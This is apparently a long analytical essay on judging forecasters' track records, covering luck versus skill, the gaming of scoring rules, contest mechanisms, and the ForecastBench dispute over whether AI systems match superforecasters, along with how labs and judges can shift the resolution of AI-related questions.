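Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified 3.1% of the accounts as skilled winners and 29% as lucky winners. The lucky winners made about 69% of the gains, and the skilled winners and market makers made the rest. Gómez-Cram argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that an informed minority, not the wisdom of the crowd, makes the market accurate.

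A 5% test can classify up to 5% of unskilled accounts as skilled by chance, so the 3.1% figure doesn't show that skill exists. Persistence is better evidence. When the researchers held out some events at random, 44% of the accounts that qualified as skilled on the other events qualified again on the held-out ones. The comparable figure for mutual-fund managers is about 10%. But a lucky view of one long-running story could have helped an account in both sets, as it could in the Good Judgment Project's random split.

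In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) ran a stricter test on geopolitical questions by checking whether skill in the earlier half of the data lasted into the later half. They grouped contracts on the same event with different deadlines, such as a US strike on Iran by February 28 or by March 31, and reversed all of an account's trades in a group together. They also split each account's profit into a part from predicting whether the event would happen and a part from predicting when.

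| | Whether it happens | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested, with at least five groups | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Accounts significant at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Accounts picked on the earlier half that were significant on the later half | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Other accounts significant on the later half | 6.4% | 9.0% |

Almost nobody showed skill at predicting whether events would happen. A few accounts showed skill at predicting when, with a higher share (7.0–10.7%) among those that had traded in at least ten groups. Most accounts picked for good timing in the earlier half did not qualify again in the later half, perhaps partly because half a record is too short to detect moderate skill reliably.

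The test may also overstate skill. The 338 groups concern only 45 storylines, so a trader with several bets on the same conflict may have been counted as right several times. In Jia and Sun's simulations, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the apparent discoveries of skill were false when they ignored the links between events, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% when they allowed for them.

Trading profit is also an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. Joshua Della Vedova, whose work appears in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time yet lost money. Automated traders were no more accurate than a coin toss but made $133 million, mostly through better execution. The skilled accounts in these studies may therefore be good at trading rather than at forecasting. Most of the evidence also comes from sports, politics and cryptocurrencies,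 so the method applies to AI forecasts more readily than the percentages do.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's record

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, is a good test case because much of his reputation rests on one essay. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop year by year until 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

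| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo offered as only one way things might go. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI companies' revenue would be high enough by 2023 to recoup training costs within about a year, and came close on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024.

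The grading has weaknesses, though. It took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who now works with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building". Without a crowd forecast from 2021 for comparison, nobody can calculate a relative score.

The 35 predictions were also far from independent. Many of the correct ones depended on a single development, the rapid improvement and commercial success of large language models, while several of the clearest misses were about other things. In an interview with Collier for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo accepted that the essay had been wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and too optimistic about new chip factories. The essay foresaw US restrictions on chip sales to China but dated them two years too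 late.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he made the technical predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, but added, "I kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years." His account seems fair. The essay described the move from chatbots to AI agents in roughly the right order, which is hard to do by chance, but the dates could easily have been a year or two off.

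Selection is also a problem, because people revisit the 2021 essay for having turned out well and rarely revisit failed scenarios from the same year. Kokotajlo's next big forecast, *AI 2027*, is a cleaner test because many people were watching before the outcomes were known. Published with colleagues in April 2025, it describes very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

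The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-bug test, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace in the published graph and 104% of the pace in a different projection from the authors' model. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. A track record should use the published graph, since that was the forecast readers saw.

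The 65% also depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping related predictions is sensible, but the authors were grading themselves and chose the method after the fact, so it is best to quote the whole range. The grading also covers only 2025, before the mathematics results of autumn 2026, and an updated grading might give a different pace.

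Without the famous essay, Kokotajlo's record still includes a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred and a strong result in the 2025 AI Digest survey. Kokotajlo's errors are also not all overestimates. The essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions.

Kokotajlo's record is more than one lucky call, but it still mostly concerns one question, how quickly language models will improve. Kokotajlo argues that moderate forecasters have kept getting AI wrong for a decade. This is true of many of them, but their errors all concern the same trend. When Collier asked how much the 2021 essay should make people trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The record supports giving Kokotajlo above-average weight on the direction and order of technical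 progress, and much less extra weight on exact dates or how society will respond.

### Dropping each episode in turn

An analyst can check any set of forecasters for windfalls in four steps:

1. Group the questions into episodes before looking at the scores.
2. Rank the forecasters on the full record, using scores relative to the crowd.
3. Remove one episode for everyone, rank the forecasters again, then put the episode back and repeat with the next one.
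4. Report each forecaster's full rank, their best and worst ranks, and the episode that changed their rank most.

In step 3, the analyst must remove the same episode for everyone. Removing each person's own best episode would compare forecasters on different questions.

In the 20-question example, removing any one ordinary question leaves the bold forecaster first, but removing the shock drops them to last. The analyst should report this as "1st of 3, but 3rd without the shock". The size of the change in score also matters, because among several hundred similar forecasters a tiny change can move someone dozens of places.

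Jia and Sun tested a program that copied the bets of successful Polymarket accounts. In simulated trading, it made 283 purchases and a profit of $44.18. A single cryptocurrency bet made $56.07, so without it the program would have lost $11.89. In a separate trial with real money, the program never placed that bet and lost about $3 on 20 purchases.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. The earlier invented record, in which forecaster A led forecaster B, shows why.

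| Episode removed | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Benchmark scores after a model release | 0.04 |
| Mathematics results | 0.06 |
| Company revenue | 0.09 |
| Chip supply | 0.15 |
| New regulation | 0.16 |
| Benchmark scores and mathematics results | −0.03 |

A stays ahead whichever single episode the analyst removes, although resampling whole episodes showed that the lead was uncertain. The last row treats the benchmark scores and the mathematics results as one episode, and removing that combined episode puts B ahead. When it is unclear where one episode ends and the next begins, the analyst should also try removing neighboring episodes together.

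The check can also reveal bad luck. Suppose a forecaster matches the steady forecaster on the 19 ordinary questions but gives the shock a 1% chance. This forecaster loses 0.17 on the shock and ends with a total of 0.02, barely better than the copier. Without the shock, both forecasters total 0.19.

If a forecaster fails the check, the successful call should still stay in their record. Deleting it permanently would penalize anyone who saw the shock coming and reward people who ignore unlikely events. The analyst should instead treat the high rank as unproven and look at the forecaster's other bold calls. If there are none, only new episodes can settle the question. With just two or three episodes, removing one can change almost anyone's rank, so the check shows only that the record is too short.

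## Detecting forecasters who play the scoring rules

The bold forecaster in the 20-question example came first because one extreme forecast happened to be right. Someone who wants to come first can make such forecasts deliberately, without believing them. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this. Under these rules an honest forecast gives the best expected score, but most contests reward rank, and the honest forecast is often not the one most likely to win.

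### Why prizes reward exaggeration

Suppose ten contestants all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 60%, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 61% instead, that contestant wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The lie worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Even saying 59% would be better for them than saying 60%, because it wins the whole prize 40% of the time.

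Suppose ten contestants all know that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the most accurate forecast wins a prize, split equally in a tie. If the event happens, someone who says 61% beats those who say 60% but loses to someone who says 62%. The exaggeration stops only when six contestants say 100% and four say 0%. Each of the six then gets a sixth of the prize 60% of the time, and each of the four gets a quarter of it 40% of the time, so everyone gets a tenth on average and nobody gains by switching. The ten forecasts still average 60%, but the expected Brier scores are 0.40 for the six and 0.60 for the four, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecaster. Anyone who took these scores at face value would conclude that all ten well-informed contestants were worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25.

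*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyzes forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, so they expect to win 20% of the time. By claiming more than 90%, they would expect to win 80% of the time.

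Real contestants play the scoring rules. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data-science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modeled the games and the likely submissions of the other entrants, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Simulations by Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that exaggeration can matter more than skill in a short contest. In a ten-question tournament, skilled forecasters would put a 50% event between about 41% and 59%, while unskilled ones could put it anywhere from 20% to 80%. Five of the skilled forecasters also took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, these five reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled forecasters and then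 the honest skilled ones.

Exaggeration shows up as poor calibration. If a contestant turns every 80% into 95%, the events they call 95% likely will happen about 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that honest overconfidence looks the same. To tell the two apart, an analyst can compare the person's contest forecasts with forecasts they made when there was no prize. The analyst can also look for sudden certainty on questions that the crowd put near 50%, where an extreme forecast makes the score depend most on luck.

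The simplest remedy is to weight forecasters by their average score over every question, ignoring prizes and finishing places. In the long run, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average by the square of the exaggeration. But if only the top few forecasters get any weight, the incentive to exaggerate returns, because getting a weight is then a prize.

### Contests with many questions

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a forecaster who is far ahead of the field can gain by hedging, which means moving their forecasts towards everyone else's, however many questions the contest has. Honesty is therefore not always the best strategy in the long run, although Aldous wrote that it is and many people assume that exaggeration stops helping once a contest has enough questions.

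Suppose a contest has 32 independent questions and one contestant knows that the likelier answer to each has a 70% chance. The others know nothing and say 50%. If the informed contestant honestly says 70%, they lose only if 13 or more questions go the unlikely way, which has a 13% chance. If they hedge by saying 60%, they lose only if 15 or more do, which has a 3% chance. Hedging makes their average Brier score worse by 0.01 but cuts their risk of losing by about three-quarters. It matters most for someone with a moderate lead. If the likelier answers had a 90% chance, the honest contestant would lose less than once in a thousand contests, so hedging would barely matter.

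Monroe and colleagues also found conditions in which two contestants report close to honestly. Both must be unsure what the other will say, and each must have a realistic chance of winning, very roughly between 20% and 80%. A small improvement in score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so the forecast with the best expected score is also close to the best one for winning. Their bound on the remaining distortion is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. A longer contest also gives the better forecaster a clearer lead, so eventually the other no longer has a realistic chance of winning.

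The proof covers only two contestants. With more, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate. They still think the best forecaster will probably win an ordinary contest with enough questions. A long contest may therefore identify a good forecaster even if everyone's forecasts are distorted.

Gaming may show up in how contestants' forecasts change once they know their rank. Leaders who hedge will move their forecasts towards the crowd's, and events they call 60% likely will happen more often than that. Contestants who are far behind will make more extreme forecasts. Organizers can reduce both effects by showing less of the leaderboard until the contest ends.

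### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone decide the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a contestant can choose from infinitely many forecasts, so some dishonest forecast must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which accurate forecasters get better odds:

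1. Give each forecaster a score S on each question, equal to 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Start each of the n forecasters with a 1/n chance of winning, then adjust it for how their score compares with the average of the others:

   chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (S − average S of the others)

3. Average each forecaster's chances over all the questions.
4. Draw one winner using these averages.

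The adjustments add up to zero, so the contestants' chances of winning always sum to 100%. In the example with ten contestants, each has a 10% chance if all of them report honestly. The one who says 61% expects a 9.999% chance, so lying no longer helps.

Honest forecasting remains the best strategy even if the outcomes of many questions are correlated. A contestant's chance of winning is an average over the questions, so the correlations don't affect what they should forecast on any one of them. But the lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of contestants, so with ten contestants even a perfect forecaster would win at most 20% of the time.

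Witkowski and colleagues propose a second mechanism for picking the best forecaster more reliably. It holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty is the best strategy only if contestants believe the questions are independent, meaning information about one question would not change their views on any other.

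AI questions often fail this condition. Suppose a contestant thinks one model release will decide eight of ten questions. If they expect to lose most of the lotteries when the model disappoints, they may gain by exaggerating all eight forecasts toward the outcomes they expect if it succeeds. An organizer could combine the two mechanisms by averaging the chances of winning within each episode and holding one lottery per episode. This should keep contestants honest as long as the episodes are independent.

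The second mechanism still needs a very long contest. Suppose one of ten contestants has a Brier score 0.025 better than the other nine, about the size of the superforecasters' lead over the public in the original ForecastBench study. That contestant has a 10.25% chance of winning each lottery, against about 9.97% for each rival. By the sample-size formula, reliably telling the better contestant from just one rival by counting lottery wins would take roughly 160,000 independent questions. Comparing their ordinary scores would take about 220, if the gap per question has a standard deviation of 0.15. No significant contest seems to have used the lottery, according to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

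### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Srinivasan and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does not involve chance. They argue that the main problem with ordinary contests is noise in the outcomes. An event either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster who correctly gave it a 5% chance will look terrible whenever it happens. WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", scores forecasts against an estimate of the true probability instead. For each forecaster and question, it works as follows:

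1. Set aside that forecaster and that question.
2. On the remaining questions, find the combination of the other forecasters that came closest to the outcomes. A simple version averages the most accurate few percent of them.
3. Use this combination to estimate the probability of the event in the question set aside.
4. Score the forecaster by the squared difference between their forecast and this estimate.

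The forecaster with the smallest total score wins. Suppose the true probability was 5%, an expert said 6% and the event happened. The expert's ordinary Brier score would be 0.88, but if the other forecasters' combined estimate was 4%, the expert's WOMAC score would be 0.0004.

On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's later scores and ranks better than ordinary scores did. The evidence that WOMAC encourages honest forecasts is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a contest can encourage honesty if it scores people against the true probability, but WOMAC only estimates that probability, and its incentives are too complicated to analyze directly.

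WOMAC also assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters' errors are independent given the true probability. Forecasters who follow the same AI news are likely to break the second assumption. If most good forecasters underestimate AI progress, the estimate will be too low as well, and the mechanism will penalize the few who see the change coming. In the 20-question example, if the estimate for the shock were 12%, the bold forecaster who said 70% would score 0.34 on that question and the steady one who said 15% would score 0.0009, even if the bold forecaster knew something the others didn't. WOMAC would therefore protect a track record from lucky calls but miss some genuine insight. It also gives excellent scores to anyone who copies the best forecasters, so contestants must not be able to see each other's forecasts.

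### Early exaggeration and late entry

Some scoring rules reward dishonesty even without a prize. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the average by the share of the time the question was open that they had a forecast in place. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this rule is improper for questions that can end early.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for a year and resolves no, and everyone can safely say 0% for the remaining 50 weeks. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Errors on the high side therefore cost very little, and the best forecast for the first two weeks is

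0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance but reports 74% improves their expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. If an event instead has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and can't happen later, the first-day forecast with the best expected score is about 88%. Questions about whether a company will release a model or announce a deal by a deadline can have the same structure.

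When forecasters exploit this rule, forecasts start too high and fall faster than the passing of time justifies. Sempere and Lawsen saw this pattern in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, though they doubt it was deliberate. Forecasters may learn to do this from the scores they get. Weighting each day by the question's planned length fixes this, because two weeks then count as 2/52 whether or not the event happens. The best forecast is then 10% again.

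The flaw matters to anyone who relies on the superforecaster label, because the company Good Judgment also recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of the site's users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the problem and that the superforecasters' own platform used a proper scoring rule.

Forecasters can also avoid the period when a question is hard by entering late, which shows up in their records as many first forecasts made shortly before questions closed. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring forecasters as if they had given the crowd's forecast until they made their own. In the earlier example, someone who joined at 90% for the last three months scored 0.01. Under this rule, that person would score 0.61 if the crowd's forecast had been 10% until then. The rule doesn't reward the people who forecast first, but it gives everyone a reason to correct a bad crowd forecast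 early.

### Choosing questions

Forecasters can improve an average Brier score by skipping difficult questions, even if they know the exact probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen show that to improve an average score of p(1 − p), a forecaster should answer only questions with a true probability below p or above 1 − p. For an average of 0.09, that means skipping everything between 10% and 90%.

Scoring relative to the crowd changes which questions are worth skipping. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster is certain it won't happen, answering 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. A forecaster whose average lead over the crowd is 0.02 would lower that average by answering, although the answer would be useful. Dominus found that the average entry on ForecastBench did better relative to the market when the price was near 50%, with a gap of 0.035 in Brier score between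 the most uncertain and the most certain questions. The gap was 0.013 among the strongest entries, so choosing uncertain questions could improve a relative score without any extra skill.

Choosing questions to improve a score can leave a difference between the questions a person answered and the ones they skipped. An analyst can sort the available questions by the crowd's forecast at the time and check whether the ones the person answered cluster near 0% and 100%, or near 50%. Requiring everyone to answer every question removes the incentive to choose selectively. ForecastBench comes close by requiring 95% coverage and counting each missing forecast as 50%. For existing records, the best available remedy is to fill the gaps with the crowd's forecast, as described earlier.

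### Withheld information and multiple accounts

A contest that ranks people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that the median forecaster among the top ten on Metaculus's leaderboard commented on about 9% of the questions they answered. One of the ten said they had learned it was better for them not to share. Metaculus began requiring at least three comments per participant in an AI forecasting contest with a $50,000 prize.

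Some people go further and spread false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a poll by an unknown firm that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. The price of a contract on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the prediction market PredictIt. A forecaster who copied that price would have made the same error as the traders who believed the poll. One remedy is to pay a group of forecasters for the accuracy of their combined forecast, which gives them a reason to share evidence and check each other's claims.

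A forecaster can raise their relative score by opening extra accounts that forecast badly. Suppose a forecaster and nine rivals all correctly give events a 60% chance, so nobody has a lead. The forecaster then opens five more accounts that always say 0%. The average Brier score of the other 14 accounts worsens from 0.24 to 0.37, which gives the forecaster a lead of 0.13 per question. The nine rivals gain the same lead, so the trick works best on questions that few others answer. Comparing people with the median forecast instead of the average score removes the gain, as long as the fake accounts are in the minority.

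A forecaster can also use several accounts to make opposite bets and publicize only the winner. On four yes-or-no questions, 16 accounts can cover every combination of answers, so one is certain to get all four right. Signs of this are accounts that submit at the same times, agree on most questions and take opposite sides on a few. Platforms can counter it by verifying identities and counting all of a person's accounts.

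Bot developers can get a similar advantage without cheating by entering several bots. Metaculus reports that it ran 62 of the 173 bots in its spring 2026 contest itself, to compare models. In July 2026, three entries from one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. If equally good entries have independent luck, the best of 5 will beat their average by about 1.2 standard deviations through luck alone, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. An analyst can avoid rewarding this by asking each developer to name one entry in advance, or by averaging all of the developer's entries.

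### Copying

A forecaster can build a good record without skill by copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen note that Metaculus's old points system rewarded answering many questions. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, judged that someone who copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within months.

Even a relative score can reward copying the crowd if it compares forecasters with the crowd's mean score, because the crowd's average forecast scores better than its members do on average, as in the earlier example of 10% and 70%. Copiers contribute nothing, and they get zero when everyone is scored against the crowd's combined forecast or the market price.

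ForecastBench takes this second approach for its market questions, which it draws from prediction platforms. Each question comes with the platform's forecast from ten days before the entries are due. The organizers noticed that several models copied it. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

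Dominus worked out how the benchmark scores a forecaster who only copies:

1. The difficulty of each question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.
2. An entry's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the difficulty, averaged over its questions. A negative number means it beat the market.
3. The benchmark adds a constant, the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026.
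4. It takes the square root of the result, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the final number the Brier Index.

A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3. But the price in the prompt was ten days older and scored 0.0076 worse, so copying it would give an index of 70.9.

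| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI system, from Cassi AI | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price in the prompt. In Dominus's test of 527 entries, none beat the market after correction for the number of tests, and 442 did significantly worse.

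Dominus says these 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the adjusted score, which compares entries with the newer due-date price, so some may have matched the older price. The test also resampled individual questions rather than episodes, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Neither problem changes the conclusion that few entries added much to the market's forecast.

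Without the price, the benchmark's own models had a typical index of 51.5, close to the 50 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. With the price, their typical index was 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

To find copiers, an analyst can count how many forecasts fall within half a percentage point of the market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had 67% of its forecasts in that range. A close match doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster will often agree with an accurate market. An entry may also have looked up the latest price instead of using the one in its prompt. The safest remedy is to score everyone against the price they could have copied, and publish the score that copying it would earn next to theirs. Hiding the price also works if forecasters can't look it up.

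An entry that scores worse than the market can still improve the market's forecast when the two are averaged. If their errors are independent, the average beats the market as long as the entry's mean squared error is less than three times the market's. Entries that start from the market price will rarely have independent errors, so the analyst should check whether averaging an entry with the price improves the Brier score.

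### Whether AI has matched superforecasters

Copying is part of a dispute that began in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute tested each leading system against the superforecasters and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind). It warned that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

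Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already criticized the benchmark in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. It replied to the parity claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. About eight superforecasters answered each question, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas the company normally uses teams of 16 or more. It added that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from data, and that the institute had not checked whether the leading systems were copying.

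The copying objection is weaker for Cassi's system than for most entries. Its index was 5.7 points higher than copying the price in the prompt would have earned, so copying that price can't explain its score. It could have gained part of its lead by looking up newer prices, but it also beat the due-date price, by a margin that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but not after.

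Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market on the September 2025 decision, giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. But this was a single decision, and their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

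Both sides could be right, because they are partly arguing about different things. The institute's result makes a large gap between the best systems and the 2024 forecasts unlikely, while Good Judgment says those forecasts understate what superforecasters can do. On market questions, the superforecasters' score depends on only 57 resolved questions, and confirming their 0.0047 gap with Cassi would probably take more than a thousand shared questions.

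The index makes the comparison harder to follow. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The market questions had become harder, which raised the constant in the index by 37%. The adjusted score is therefore a better basis for weights. The index is also not a proper score, because for a single question it depends on the absolute error. A reader pointed this out after the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The institute agreed but said the rankings were unaffected, since they follow the average Brier score.

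Metaculus's contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, when they led by 20 points per question, but the lead had shrunk to 1.25 by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of only 0.26, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). These are team scores. In Metaculus's individual rankings for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

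In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so this view is not disinterested, but de Neufville also notes that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of near-parity between people and bots than ForecastBench's because both faced the same questions at the same time. But as Good Judgment notes, those questions resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence of who is better at forecasting AI several years ahead.

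## Handling outcomes that insiders, labs or judges can change

On many AI questions, people other than the forecasters can change the outcome. An AI company can postpone a launch, an evaluator can choose between two ways of running a test, and whoever resolves the question can read its wording strictly or loosely. Employees may also learn the answer weeks before the public. A good score on such a question may not reflect skill at forecasting AI, so an analyst should check who could have changed each outcome and who could have known it early.

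| Who has influence | What they can do | What a good score may partly reflect |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Choose release dates, product names, published benchmarks and declared risk levels | Understanding of the company's plans and incentives |
| Evaluator | Choose the test setup, the tasks and the models to run | A good guess about how the test will be run |
| Judge who resolves the question | Decide whether an event fits the wording | A good guess about the judge's reading |
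| Insider | Bet on an answer that is still secret | Access to confidential information |

### Decisions inside AI companies

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

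Suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October, and two forecasters had said 85% and 60%. OpenAI did not release it by then, so their Brier scores would be 0.72 and 0.36. The gap is poor evidence about who understands AI progress better, because OpenAI had already built the model and the question tested how well people could predict the company's safety decisions. That skill helps with planning around release dates, but someone can have it and still be bad at forecasting what models will be able to do. If the question had asked about any successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of November, the ranking would have reversed, with scores of 0.02 and 0.16.

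A company can change the answer to even a carefully written release question in several ways. The market-data site Struct shows the rules of a Polymarket contract, used by 448 traders, on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. The rules counted an open beta as a release but not a closed one. Google had to announce publicly that the model was available, and the product had to be named Gemini 3.0 or be a recognized successor to Gemini 2.0. Google therefore controlled the date, the name and the announcement.

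Companies also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI found that many respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey expected labs to hold back high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench because they would attract scrutiny. This helps explain why the median forecast was 20 points too low. Those respondents may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged the companies' incentives, and their accuracy scores combine both judgments.

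A company can also remove the thing a question asks about. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its "persuasion" risk level from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the organizers left the question unresolved. A stricter judge could have resolved it as no, since the level never reached high. The median forecast of 40% would then have scored 0.16, improving the median's average over the four risk questions from 0.26 to 0.23. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so this one decision determines whether the group did better or worse than that.

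Leaving the question out seems fairer, because nobody knows what level OpenAI would have declared, but it can still bias a forecaster's record. If companies tend to drop a category when it becomes awkward for them, the remaining questions will make the companies' risks look lower than they are and favor forecasters who expected low risk.

### Tests that change

The leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, and ARC Prize verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

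Suppose a question had asked whether any model would score at least 90% by the end of November, without specifying the setup. One forecaster said 80% and another said 30%.

| | Forecaster at 80% | Forecaster at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the adapted run counts | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Both readings are reasonable. ARC Prize verified the adapted run, but a question about "the" score on a test usually means the standard version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so Anthropic leads if only standard runs count, and OpenAI leads if adapted runs do.

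An analyst who is unsure can give each reading a probability. If w is the probability that the adapted run should count, the 80% forecaster's expected lead is

0.45w − 0.55(1 − w) = w − 0.55

The 80% forecaster comes out ahead only if w is above 55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The midpoint also helps with forecasts of quantities, because a dispute can change which of two people was closer only if the possible outcomes fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between their forecasts.

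In the AI Digest survey, the organizers revised the outcome for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. A forecast of 65% had been more accurate than one of 75%, and the revision reversed that ranking. The test also changed between December 2024, when people made their forecasts, and the question's resolution. Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes, notes that a major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks and that about 10% of them rely on live data from the web.

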